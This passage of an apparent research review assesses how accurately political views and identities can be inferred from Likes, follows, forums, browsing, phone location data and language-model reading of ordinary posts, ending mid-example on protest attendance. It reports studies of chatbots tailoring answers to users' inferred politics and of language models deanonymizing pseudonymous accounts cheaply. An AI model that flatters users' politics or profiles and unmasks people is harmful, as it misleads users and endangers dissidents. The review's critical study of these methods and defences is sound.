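Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied Facebook Likes, which users click to show approval of a page, such as one for a band or a restaurant. Their data came from 58,466 American volunteers who shared their profiles and Likes through a Facebook app called myPersonality. They arranged the data as a grid with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 pages. A cell held 1 if the person had liked that page and 0 otherwise. About 10 million cells, or about 0.3% of the grid, held a 1.

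A model with 55,814 features and fewer than 10,000 labelled people could easily fit chance patterns. The team therefore compressed the grid with singular value decomposition, which finds columns that tend to go together. If people who like one country singer also tend to like another singer and a make of truck, a single number can record how far a person shares those tastes. The researchers kept the 100 most informative numbers, or components, for each person. This step needs no political labels, so it could include volunteers who had not stated their politics.

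Logistic regression then turned the components into a prediction:

log-odds of being a Democrat = a + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + … + b₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Here C₁ to C₁₀₀ are a person's components, and the regression fits the constant a and the weights b. The researchers tested the model on held-out people, a tenth of the sample at a time.

The model scored an AUC of 0.85 at telling Democrats from Republicans, which means that, given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 85% of the time. Judging one person alone is harder. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for survey data, this score corresponds to about 77% accuracy when the person is equally likely to belong to either party. The paper's abstract describes the model as right "in 85% of cases", and later writers have repeated the figure in that form. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a journal article, describes the study as predicting sexuality, ethnicity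 or political attitudes in more than 80% of cases. Kosinski's later study of faces also reported accuracy on pairs. Given photographs of one liberal and one conservative, its algorithm could pick out the liberal about 72% of the time.

Even 77% is well above the roughly 64% that Kim and Zilinsky got from five demographic facts, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the two studies covered different people. The Facebook volunteers were about 26 years old on average. Their political labels came from an optional profile field, and only 9,752 of them, about one in six, had usable labels, so the model was tested only on people who had chosen to state their politics. The researchers also left pages about politics in the data, so a Like for Barack Obama counted as a clue.

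### Follows on Twitter

The political scientist Pablo Barberá used a different kind of model, which needs no labelled examples. In *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together* (Barberá, 2015), he started from the assumption that people prefer to follow politicians whose views are close to their own. Following someone costs a little attention, and it may bring unwelcome opinions, so the choice should carry some information. The model gives every user and every political account a position on one scale, and it predicts who follows whom:

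log-odds that a user follows an account = popularity of the account + political interest of the user − γ × (user's position − account's position)²

The popularity term is needed because people of all views follow a president, and the interest term because some users follow dozens of politicians. Only the last term concerns ideology. As an invented example, suppose that the first two terms add up to −1 and that γ, which sets how much distance matters, is 1. A user at the same position as the account then has a 27% chance of following it. The chance falls to 12% at a distance of 1 and to under 1% at a distance of 2.

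The model is not given any user's political position. It estimates the positions that best explain all the follows at once, so accounts with many followers in common end up close together. Barberá first estimated the positions of 318 American politicians, media outlets and other political accounts from a sample of 10,000 users who each followed at least ten of them. He then estimated the positions of the remaining users one at a time.

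The model's estimates of the positions of members of Congress correlated with those calculated from their votes at 0.94 in the House and 0.95 in the Senate. Most of that agreement comes from the gap between the parties. The correlation was 0.55 among Republicans alone and 0.61 among Democrats alone. The model did less well in some European countries with several large parties. In Britain, for example, it gave the Liberal Democrats almost the same position as the Conservatives, their coalition partners at the time.

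Barberá also checked ordinary users' positions against public records. He matched 2,707 users to campaign donations by name and area. Of those to the right of the middle of the scale, 90% had given to Republicans, and of those to the left, 98% had given to Democrats. Overall, about 95% had given to the party their position suggested. In Ohio, most users registered as Republicans stood to the right of most users registered as Democrats.

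These are strong results for people who follow politics closely. Almost 33 million accounts followed at least one of the 318 political accounts. Barberá kept 301,537 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, by removing accounts that were inactive, were outside the United States, followed fewer than three political accounts, or had not mentioned Obama or Romney at least three times before the 2012 election. He wanted informed users who could help to place the politicians. But the model has little information about a person who follows no politicians, and people who donate to campaigns are unusually committed. In a country where people follow the ruler's account out of caution, the model could also wrongly count them as supporters.

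### Forums on Reddit

Likes and follows can be openly political. Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints*, tested how well political ideology can be predicted when political activity is taken out. They used Reddit, which has many thousands of forums on particular interests. They collected up to 1,000 recent posts and 1,000 recent comments from each of about 91,000 users, and recorded which forums each user had taken part in. They then removed the most popular political forums, compressed the table of users and forums into 500 components, and applied logistic regression, much as Kosinski and colleagues had done.

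The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of up to 90.63% on the economic left-right dimension of ideology, but this figure is also an AUC.

| | Economic: left or right | Social: authoritarian or libertarian |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, centrists left out | 82.38% | 82.02% |
| Always guessing the larger group | 56.06% | 78.99% |
| AUC | 0.906 | 0.787 |
| Accuracy, centrists included | 57.65% | 55.94% |
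| Always guessing the largest of three groups | 36.63% | 52.84% |

The two accuracies in the first row are similar, but only the economic one is a large improvement on guessing. Left and right were nearly the same size, so guessing would have been right far less often than the model's 82%. On the social dimension, libertarians made up about four-fifths of the users, so the model was only three percentage points more accurate than guessing "libertarian" every time. AUC doesn't depend on the size of the groups, although Kitchener and colleagues distrust it here because the groups were so uneven. A score of 0.787 corresponds to about 71% accuracy with groups of equal size, so the forums did carry some information about social views.

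Leaving out centrists made the task much easier. About a third of the users had described themselves as centrists on the economic dimension, and accuracy fell to 58% when the researchers included them. The researchers had justified the exclusion by arguing that centrists were scattered among the other users with no pattern of their own, and might not be revealing their real views. Even if that is true, anyone applying the model to a whole population would have to account for centrists.

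The researchers also tested how much activity the model needed to make useful predictions. For about 7,000 users who were each active in at least 200 forums, they gave the model a random selection of each user's forums. Ten forums were too few to be useful. With about 80, accuracy on the economic dimension reached 80%, close to the result from the full data. Adding the text of users' comments hardly improved accuracy, and comments alone gave only 73% accuracy, although language models now get more from text.

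The labels came from a forum called r/PoliticalCompassMemes, where people make jokes about ideologies they oppose. Users attach a tag to their name, such as "libertarian left", that usually reflects their result on an online quiz called the Political Compass. A script recorded the tag of everyone who had commented on the forum's 1,000 most popular posts. The labels are therefore self-reported, and some people may have picked a false tag as a joke. Kitchener and colleagues thought this was a minor problem.

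A bigger problem is that people who visit such a forum enjoy arguing about ideology and display their own next to every comment. The researchers acknowledge that these users' hobbies may be more closely tied to their politics than other people's are, which would make them easier to classify. They also suggest that members of one forum could be harder to classify because they probably share more interests than Reddit users in general, which leaves the model fewer differences to work with. The researchers could not remove every political forum from the data either. Right-wing users posted more in a forum on risky share trading, for instance, and libertarians posted more in one on Bitcoin. Neither forum belongs to a party, but an interest in either could be partly political.

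### Browsing records with survey answers

In web-tracking studies, participants agree to install software that records the sites they visit, and their answers to a survey about their politics serve as the labels. Most of them haven't made their views public, and the researchers don't have to leave out those who seem hard to classify.

In *Predicting Voting Behavior Using Digital Trace Data*, Bach, Kern and colleagues (2019) followed 1,991 members of a German online panel for four months around the federal election of September 2017. Tracking software recorded the websites they visited on computers and phones, and the apps they opened. The researchers turned these records into 11,999 features, most of which measured the time a person spent on one site or app. They used three-quarters of the people to train a model that combines many decision trees, and tested it on the rest. The table gives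 the AUC for each outcome.

| Outcome | Survey facts such as age and income | Browsing and apps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided before the election | 0.608 | 0.607 | 0.633 |
| Voted | 0.667 | 0.605 | 0.654 |
| Voted for the AfD | 0.575 | 0.581 | 0.624 |
| Voted for the Greens | 0.676 | 0.691 | 0.696 |

Bach and colleagues chose the AfD, a right-wing populist party, and the Greens because they expected voters at the two ends of German politics to be the easiest to identify. Even so, four months of browsing data predicted votes about as well as a handful of background facts. About 13% of voters in the test data had chosen the AfD. Using browsing alone, the model found 29% of these voters, and 26% of the people it flagged had actually voted for the party. Its overall accuracy was 80%, while flagging no one would have been 87% accurate. This comparison is slightly unfair to the model because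 the researchers had set the cut-off to catch more of the smaller group.

The same browsing features predicted gender with an AUC of 0.86 and whether a person was under 25 with an AUC of 0.87, so the weak predictions of how people voted were not due to poor records.

In *Predicting political attitudes from web tracking data*, Kirkizh, Ulloa and colleagues (2024) used 19 million website visits by 1,003 people in Germany, recorded over three months in 2019. They tried to predict each person's answers to 15 survey questions on matters such as immigration, climate change and trust in parliament. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the actual answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Only interest in politics, at 0.15, and support for a democratic political system, at 0.13, scored clearly above zero, and the second result disappeared when the researchers repeated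 the test more often. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.15 is enough to guess correctly about 55% of the time whether a person is in the more or less politically interested half of the population.

Some of this weakness came from the method. Kirkizh and colleagues dropped visits of less than a minute, which left 1.6 million of the 19 million, and then sorted the sites into broad categories such as shopping, travel or news. Their data therefore showed how often someone read the news but not whether the newspaper was left-wing or right-wing. Bach and colleagues kept individual sites separate but still did poorly.

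A third German study, *Can online behavior predict political attitudes?* (Pankowska, Morselli and Bach, 2023, conference slides), had a similar result. About 2,100 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) around the 2021 election. Up to six months of browsing and app data predicted their position about as well as age, gender, education and immigration status did, with errors of 1.89 and 1.91 respectively on the researchers' measure. Combining the two kinds of data didn't make the predictions more accurate.

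### People who advertise their politics

The Reddit and Facebook scores are hard to compare directly with the German ones because the studies differ in country, method and sample size. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (2013), Cohen and Ruths removed most of these differences by applying one method to three groups of American Twitter users. They were also checking their own field's results, since Ruths had co-written one of the earlier studies that reported accuracy above 90%.

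The first group consisted of 397 governors and members of Congress. The second was 1,837 people whose profiles clearly declared a party or ideology. The third was meant to represent ordinary users. Cohen and Ruths started from 10,000 Americans whose profiles mentioned no party. They picked out up to ten tweets by each user that contained a political hashtag. To avoid selecting people who were easy to classify, they used only hashtags that politicians of both parties used about equally. Five paid workers read each user's tweets and judged whether the user was a Republican or a Democrat, and the user stayed in the group if at least three workers agreed. This left 262 people.

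| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Politicians | 91% |
| Self-declared partisans | 84% |
| Ordinary users who sometimes mention politics | 68% |

Democrats made up 60% of the last group, so labeling everyone a Democrat would have scored only eight points lower than the study's model. According to the abstract, earlier scores were nearly 30% too high, based on a comparison of the best earlier results, of up to 95%, with "barely 65%" for ordinary users. But in the study's own detailed results, accuracy is 23 points lower for ordinary users than for politicians.

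The drop came from a difference in how people wrote. Politicians in the same party repeated the same tags, while ordinary Democrats and Republicans talked about much the same things in much the same words. The tag "#obamacare" ranked fifth among politicians but 4,113th among ordinary users. Sample size can't explain the drop, because the politicians were also a small group and had the highest score.

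Models also performed worse on groups they weren't trained on. Cohen and Ruths write in their introduction that a model trained on politicians was right about only 11% of ordinary users, but this contradicts their detailed results, where no score is below 54%. A model that was wrong 89% of the time on a two-way choice would be very useful, since reversing its answers would make it right 89% of the time. The detailed scores still support their main point, because a model trained on one group was always less accurate on neighbouring groups than on its own.

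Even the 68% accuracy is probably an overestimate, because the sample included only ordinary users who had said enough about politics for strangers to agree on their party. About 3% of the original 10,000 qualified. Cohen and Ruths thought it virtually impossible to get good labels for the rest with the means they had.

The same selection can unintentionally produce very high scores. In *Predicting Twitter Users' Political Orientation*, Cardaioli, Kaliyar and colleagues (2020) reported accuracy of up to 93% in classifying Italians as left-wing or right-wing from their tweets. They found many of the users among people who commented on or shared political parties' posts, and kept only accounts on which at least three-quarters of the human judges agreed. The 93% shows that a model can recognise people whose politics are already obvious to a reader. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017)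 had similarly written in *Beyond Binary Labels* that the field's predictions from posts had worked only for publicly declared liberals and conservatives.

Kirkizh and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Praet, Guess and others in which Likes for political pages were the strongest predictors of ideology, while Likes for sport, food or music had no significant effect. People who declare a party on their profile are also likely to like that party's pages, so they supply both the label and the best predictors, while people who keep quiet about their politics supply neither. The high scores therefore come from people who weren't hiding their views, which is the main limitation for a government interested in hidden opposition.

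Two other differences could explain part of the gap. One is the amount of data. Bach and colleagues trained on about 1,500 people, Kitchener and colleagues on tens of thousands, and faint patterns take many examples to find. Bach and colleagues accept that a company such as Google, with more records over a longer time, might do better, but they doubt it would do much better. They cite a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which more than a quarter of American respondents said the interests Facebook had inferred for them, including political ones, were inaccurate. The other difference is the country. Germany has several parties and less partisan media than the United States, so people's browsing there may reveal less about their politics. None of the studies discussed here tracked Americans' browsing as carefully, and we can't tell from the German scores what such a study would find.

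Studies from 2026 used much more data but did not test their models on people who keep their politics to themselves. Conway and Boxell's card model and the 2026 study of Reddit conversations both took their labels from people who had shown their politics by donating to a cause or taking part in partisan forums. Both models may work on more private people too. To find out, researchers would have to ask a broad sample of people about their politics and test the model on all of them, as the German teams did, but with a far larger sample and a newer model.

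## Ordinary writing read by language models

Most of the models in the last section had to learn from people whose politics the researchers already knew. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't need new labelled examples for each task. Learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text teaches them many of the links between people's opinions, tastes, home towns and ways of speaking. Someone can then show a model a stranger's comments and ask which party the writer probably supports.

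The limit on accuracy still applies, but a language model may come closer to it than earlier classifiers did, and its user needs neither training data nor much statistical skill.

### Personal facts from old comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models could infer personal attributes from Reddit comments. The researchers read 5,814 comments from 520 public profiles, written between 2012 and 2016, and recorded what they could tell about eight attributes, including age, sex, location, job and income. They then gave the comments to nine language models. GPT-4 did best, matching the researchers' answer on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and least accurate on income (63%). In one made-up example from the paper, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn",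 and GPT-4 infers that the writer is in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader about facts that such a reader could find in the comments. The researchers chose comments from forums where people were likely to mention personal details, and scored the models only on facts that they themselves felt at least "quite certain" about. The figure therefore doesn't cover people whose comments revealed nothing personal. The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 had memorised the comments during training, and found little sign of this beyond a few common links and quotations.

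The biggest change was in the money and time required. The researchers spent about 112 hours on the labelling and estimated that the models needed 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the time.

Politics wasn't one of the eight attributes. Guessing it from those attributes wouldn't be very reliable, since Kim and Zilinsky got only about 64% accuracy from five demographic facts. That result doesn't show whether ordinary writing reveals more.

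### Party from everyday conversation

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. Their first dataset came from Debate.org, a site where two people argue for and against a proposition. It contained 22,265 arguments from 2007 to 2018 and 3,511 users who had stated a party on their profiles (1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats). The second covered the Reddit users described earlier, 993 Republicans and 999 Democrats, whom the researchers had classed by their standing in a conservative or a Democratic forum. For each Reddit user, the researchers collected up to 100 recent comments, left out everything from the two partisan forums, and joined each person's comments in the same forum into one text.

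OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download and run, read the texts one at a time. For each text, the model had to name a party and give a confidence score from 1 to 5. The researchers then combined the guesses about each user in three ways.

In an invented example, a model reads five texts by one person. It guesses Republican three times, with confidence 1, 1 and 2, and Democrat twice, with confidence 3 and 5. A majority vote labels this person Republican. Weighting each guess by its confidence gives Republican 4 points and Democrat 8, so the answer becomes Democrat. A third method keeps only the guesses with the highest confidence, here the single 5, and also gives Democrat. This third method did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of site, model and type of text.

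The table shows GPT-4o's macro F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for the two parties. When the groups are nearly equal in size, as they were here, random guessing scores about 0.5, and macro F1 is usually close to accuracy.

| Type of text | Each text alone | Each user, from the most confident guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, general topics | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| Debate.org, politics | 0.711 | 0.750 |
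| Reddit, general topics | 0.606 | 0.799 |
| Reddit, politics | 0.776 | 0.829 |

The jump on Reddit's general topics, from 0.606 to 0.799, came from very few texts. GPT-4o's most confident guesses covered only 2.4 of the average user's roughly 21 texts. Its F1 was above 0.8 where its confidence was highest, and it did no better than chance where its confidence was lowest. Apparently one or two texts revealed a user's politics, while most of the others revealed little. This differs from the usual account, in which many weak clues add up. In a separate comparison on the Reddit data, F1 was 0.642 when every text counted equally and 0.689 when only the most confident guesses were kept.

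Some topics revealed much more than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o did almost as well with arguments about religion (0.742) as with politics, followed by science (0.698) and health (0.687). Sport, music, fashion and films revealed the least. The ranking was similar for both models and on both sites. Topics tended to reveal more if their vocabulary was closer to that of politics, or if more of the people discussing them also took part in political discussions. These two traits were correlated, so it's hard to say how much is due to the subject and how much to politically active people talking the same way whatever the topic.

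Some of the model's most confident and accurate guesses were for texts containing "abortion" or "minimum wage," terms that Republicans and Democrats used about equally. The model therefore didn't depend only on words that one party uses more. It presumably relied more on what the writer said about abortion than on the word itself.

### How non-political the text was

On Reddit, "general" forums were all those that GPT-4o had not put in the politics category based on their descriptions. The most visited included FOXNEWS, climateskeptics, AskLibertarians and MarchAgainstNazis. Many of the comments there were probably political, and merely posting in some of these forums is a clue to a person's views.

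The researchers therefore ran a stricter test. They trained a classifier on text from half of the users to recognise political text, then deleted whatever it flagged in the general texts of the other half. GPT-4o's F1 on the remaining text was 0.722 for Reddit and 0.670 for Debate.org, so it kept most of its ability. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.745 on the filtered Reddit texts, slightly higher than the larger GPT-4o.

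This filter was unreliable on Reddit, where its macro F1 for telling political from other texts was 0.673, against 0.800 on Debate.org. It must have missed a good deal of political writing on Reddit, so the true figure for non-political comments there could be lower than 0.722. The Debate.org figure of 0.670 is probably the safer estimate because the filter worked better there, and it is only a little above what Kim and Zilinsky got from five demographic facts.

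The researchers trained several conventional classifiers on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. On single Debate.org texts about general topics, a logistic regression on weighted word counts scored 0.612, which was statistically no different from GPT-4o's 0.619. GPT-4o did better when the researchers combined each user's texts, scoring 0.649 against 0.577 for the same regression. On Reddit, it scored 0.689 per user and the best conventional classifier scored 0.619. These per-user scores are lower than those in the table, probably because each round of testing used only a fifth of the texts.

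Part of GPT-4o's lead came from how the researchers combined the guesses. They used confidence only for the language models, on the grounds that conventional classifiers don't produce it. But logistic regression gives a probability for each guess, which they could have used in the same way. With a plain majority vote for both, the gap on Reddit shrinks to 0.642 against 0.619. The language models' clearer advantage is that they got these results without labelled examples.

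### Who was in the test

The Reddit users had earned approval in a partisan forum, and the Debate.org users had listed a party on their profiles. The researchers accept that both groups are more willing than average to show their politics. They may also mention politics more often when they talk about cars or films. Both datasets left out independents and people who support neither party, so the models chose between Republicans and Democrats, who were about equally represented. Adding independents lowered accuracy in Kim and Zilinsky's test, and a language model would face the same difficulty with the general public. All the texts were in English, and all the labels were for American parties.

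Stereotyping is another risk. A model that has learned from online text to associate certain hobbies and phrases with each party will tend to misclassify people who don't fit those patterns, as demographic models did with Black Republicans. The study doesn't break down its errors by group, so it can't show how large this problem is.

Finally, the models may have been trained on some of the test material. Debate.org's arguments and the profiles with the party labels had been public for years, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what it trained GPT-4o on, so nobody outside the company can rule this out. This is less likely for the Reddit results, because the researchers collected each user's latest comments in or after September 2024, and their version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024.

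### Newer models

Both of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and no one seems to have published the same test with current ones. The closest results are mixed. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (2026) had several models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, classify informal political posts using a profile that a model had written from each poster's earlier posts. The best profiles gave an average accuracy of 63.4%, which is modest for people openly discussing politics.

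Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied private chatbot conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot as they normally would, mostly for coursework, advice and practical questions, making about 90 queries each. Two models then read each student's conversations and wrote a paragraph describing the student's political views. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's descriptions at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. The models often declined to guess, usually because nothing in the conversations related to politics.

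These students hadn't advertised their politics, so this sample is closer to the general public than partisan Reddit users are. The measure is much looser, though, because a cautious paragraph can seem somewhat accurate to many people. Of the 38 students, 17 called themselves liberal or very liberal, so a model that described every student as mildly liberal might have scored fairly well. The researchers didn't test such a fixed description.

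Current systems can place people politically when those people have stated some opinions. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. In most conversations, an invented user gave views on one subject, such as abortion or climate change, and later asked the system to place them on a scale from 0 to 10. On the subjects where the users held five different positions, every system put them in the right order. Inferring politics from stated opinions is much easier than inferring it from writing about recipes or car repairs.

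### Chatbots that adapt to the user's politics

A chatbot may guess a user's politics and adjust its answers without being asked to. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT accounts views typical of Republican or Democratic voters on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions on other topics in new chats. The "Republican" accounts got more answers that mentioned the economy and local concerns, while the "Democratic" accounts got more that mentioned democracy and global concerns. The study was small, with three accounts, and the researchers compared the answers by reading them.

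Jain and colleagues measured the effect by having the students rate how closely short explanations of policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, matched their own views. The models wrote each explanation both with and without the student's past conversations. Past conversations alone made no significant difference. But when a model had described a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale, than when it had declined to guess.

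Timoneda found that current systems handle this very differently. On a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (it should be legal in all cases), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position in all 900 of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. On climate change, four of the six systems gave nearly the same answer to all users.

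A model can agree with someone who has just spoken against abortion without guessing their wider politics. To separate agreement from guessing, Timoneda had the same users then ask about gun control, which they hadn't mentioned. Only Grok 4.3's answers on gun control followed the user's position on abortion. The other systems could place these users on the scale, but their answers about guns didn't reflect this.

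For political inference, conversations with a chatbot matter more than the answers. They are another digital trace, held by the company that runs the chatbot, and they often contain things people wouldn't post in public.

### From an account to a name

Guessing the party of someone who attacks the government under a pseudonym adds nothing, because they have already stated their dissent. The observer still needs their name. As noted earlier, matching people by writing style or lists of apps has worked poorly in large populations. Language models can use much more of what a person writes, including remarks about work, places and interests.

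In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed LinkedIn links and other direct identifiers from the data of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. An automated system with web access then correctly named 226 of them (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right. In a separate test that matched Hacker News accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles, their method found 45.1% of the matches at 99% precision. An older method without language models found 0.1%.

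Accounts without such links were harder to match. When the researchers tried to match the same people across different film forums on Reddit, they found only 2.8% of them at 99% precision. They also tried to identify scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had published with some details removed. Of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the system named 11. The researchers judged nine of those names correct but had no certain way to check.

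The researchers say that the Hacker News users were probably easier to identify than most people, since anyone who links to a LinkedIn profile may not care much about anonymity. A careful dissident would be harder to identify. In most of the tests, the person sought was also certain to be among the candidates, and more of the identifications would be wrong if most targets had no match in the data. But the researchers estimate that the web search costs one to four dollars per profile. Until recently, this kind of work took an investigator hours, which protected most pseudonymous writers because nobody would spend that long on them.

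### Removing the clues

The obvious defence is to remove revealing details from the text. Staab and colleagues ran their dataset of Reddit comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that blanks out names, places, dates, ages and similar items. GPT-4 still inferred location with 55% accuracy, down from about 86%, even though the tool had removed every place name it detected. The tool worked best on facts the writer had stated outright, where accuracy across the attributes fell from 85% to 44%. On the facts human readers had found hardest to infer, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, because the clues were things like local slang.

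*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024) describes a method for anonymizing text with language models. One model infers the writer's attributes and identifies the clues it used, then another rewrites those passages. These steps repeat for several rounds. Even small models running on a user's own computer protected the text better than commercial tools did. *GraphProfiler* (2026) traces each inference back to particular posts, which could help people decide what to rewrite or delete.

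Because rewriting leaves some clues behind, *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) combines it with changes designed to make a model refuse to guess. On openly available models, this cut the accuracy of guesses from about 50% to below 5%. But the remaining clues stay in the text, where a different model or a human reader might still find them.

AI companies' built-in refusals also offer limited protection. In the 2023 tests, Google's models refused about 11% of requests to profile someone, Anthropic's refused 3% and Meta's refused none. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o gave a usable guess about party for 96% to 97% of the texts. Even if a company tightens its rules, it can't enforce them on someone who runs a downloaded model. Llama-3.1-8B, which can be downloaded, did well enough on Reddit text to make that a realistic option.

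The tests of these defences focused mostly on facts such as age, job and location, so they don't show how well rewriting would hide political leaning. That is probably harder, because a complaint about traffic still makes sense without the street name, but a comment on religion or healthcare loses its point without the opinion. The filter that Lee and colleagues used gives a rough idea of what deleting openly political text would achieve, and GPT-4o still did much better than chance on the remaining text.

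Deleting or rewriting old posts may also come too late, because archives may already hold copies. The Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues studied in 2023 came from an archive and were at least seven years old.

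## Location data and presence at protests

People who carry a phone leave a record of where they go, even if they never post anything online. An observer might try to use that record to work out whether a particular phone was at a protest, who owns it, and what the owner believes. There is good evidence that phone data can measure the size and origins of a crowd, and that a determined observer can identify the owners of some phones. There is no good evidence of how often such attempts succeed. The evidence that location reveals a person's party, beyond what their home address already suggests, is weak.

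### How phones leave location records

A mobile network has to identify which tower a phone is using in order to connect its calls, and phone companies record the time and tower of each contact. *Estimating Attendance From Cellular Network Data* (2015) treats these records as scattered samples of the owner's approximate position, because a phone generates them only when it uses the network.

Satellite positioning is more precise than positioning by cell tower. The phone calculates its own position from the signals of several satellites, and that position stays on the phone unless an app or the operating system sends it to a company. Indoors, phones often estimate their position from nearby Wi-Fi networks instead. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution*, whose data include 7.6 million phone positions, reports errors ranging from a few metres for satellite positions to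 hundreds of metres for tower positions.

Advertising data starts with the same positions. When someone lets an app use their location, the app may pass it to advertising companies along with the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same device across apps. Brokers then pool records from many sources, so their data can mix precise and rough positions. The broker Mobilewalla, for example, buys its data from advertisers, other brokers and internet service providers, according to BuzzFeed News.

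These errors matter most at the edge of a crowd. If recorded positions can be wrong by 100 metres in any direction, a square plaza 200 metres on each side could appear to contain phones from an area almost four times as large.

Investigators of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 also had difficulty telling from phone records whether someone had been inside the building. emptywheel's *FBI Seems Confident in the Granularity of Their Capitol Cell Tower Dumps*, a post on a national security blog, quotes an affidavit about a phone that had used a tower serving an area that includes the building's interior. Someone standing outside might have used the same tower, although, according to the post, the FBI seemed confident in the precision of these records. In another case, a Wi-Fi record placed a defendant's iPhone just northeast of the building. Reason's *42 People Now Face Federal Charges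 for the Capitol Riot* reports that investigators obtained that record only after they had identified the defendant by other means, and that photographs supported the record.

No source of location data covers everyone. A phone company has records only of phones that use its network, and these can have gaps. T-Mobile's data for 6 January contained significantly fewer devices than the company would expect, according to an affidavit cited in emptywheel's *How Google's GeoFence Captured "Lions Not Sheep" Lisa Homer*. Data from the broker SafeGraph cover roughly 10% of the US population, according to Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Human mobility patterns are associated with experienced partisan segregation*. Mobilewalla's chief executive, Anindya Datta, told BuzzFeed News that the company had location data for 30% to 60% of the people in any given US location on average.

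Such data may also capture some groups better than others. Zhang and colleagues cite a check against North Carolina voter records, which found that SafeGraph was less likely to capture older and non-White voters. Their own comparison with census figures found that it over-sampled minority, poorer and Democratic-leaning communities. Both findings could be right, since the first concerned voters and the second all residents, but it is unclear how the data would skew measurements of a crowd.

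*The Effect of Partisanship and Political Advertising on Close Family Ties* (2017) used SafeGraph data on more than 10 million phones and inferred each owner's politics from how their home precinct had voted. The sample's Democratic share of the two-party vote was 51.6%, against a true national figure of 51.1%. This close match shows that the phones came from a politically balanced set of neighbourhoods, but not that the method was right about any one owner.

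### Was the phone at the protest?

Rotman and Shalev (2022), in *Using Location Data From Mobile Phones to Study Participation in Mass Protests*, examined a six-week campaign of mass protest in Israel in 2011. They argue that phone data improve estimates of how many people attend large demonstrations and which groups they come from. Because the records include detailed times and places, they can also show when and where different social and political sectors joined the campaign, and which other sectors they joined with. A survey at a single march could hardly show this, since it would cover only one day. Their findings address both the causes and the consequences of taking part. As with election totals, though, such a study can be accurate about groups and still be unreliable about whether a given person took part.

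Sobolev, Chen and colleagues (2020) used phone location data on more than 10 million people to estimate the size of protests during the Women's March of 2017. Their estimates correlated strongly with news reports and with counts of tweets from each place. None of these measures is exact. *Image as Data* (2018) calls reliable measurement of crowd size an open problem, and its own method, counting faces in protest photographs, had a correlation of 0.76 with published estimates for the Women's March on a logarithmic scale. The agreement between such different methods is still good evidence that phone data can show which protests were larger.

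Phone-based counts can correlate perfectly with true crowd sizes and still be wrong, for example if they miss nine in ten protesters in every city. To estimate actual crowd sizes, researchers have to correct for the people missing from the data.

*Social and Spatial Clustering of People at Humanity's Largest Gathering* (2016) lists the corrections needed when using one phone company's call records to study the Kumbh, a religious festival in India. In 2013, 71.3% of people in India had a wireless subscription. Among customers who used their phones at least once at the festival, about 40.4% did so on any given day. Based on these two figures alone, call records would miss about 71% of the people present on a given day, even if every company shared its data. The researchers also had to allow for their company's market share in each state and for people who never used their phones at the festival,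 a number they found difficult to estimate. Today's smartphones contact the network far more often, so the gap should be smaller, but it still depends on who brings a phone and leaves it on.

In *Isolation and Insurrection* (2023), Sonin, Van Dijcke and Wright studied the 6 January protest at the Capitol using data from a panel of 40 million devices. They knew only the census block group where each device usually spent its time, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. They used earlier records to separate people who came for the protest from tourists, security staff and members of Congress. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Animation*, from the same project, maps the home areas of devices that visited the Capitol that day and on the previous four Wednesdays.

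Comparing a protest day with an ordinary day works well for estimating how many phones were present because of the protest. If 500 phones in a hypothetical dataset visit a place on a normal Wednesday and 5,000 visit on the day of a protest, about 4,500 of them probably came because of the protest, but the comparison does not show which ones.

### An example of who gets counted

An observer who wants to name protesters has to decide for each phone whether its owner was protesting. The table gives an invented example of a protest in a city square. The observer's data cover 40% of phones. One protester in five has left their phone at home or switched it off, and everyone else inside the boundary has theirs with them.

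| Group | People inside the boundary | Phones in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Protesters | 5,000 | 1,600 |
| Residents | 800 | 320 |
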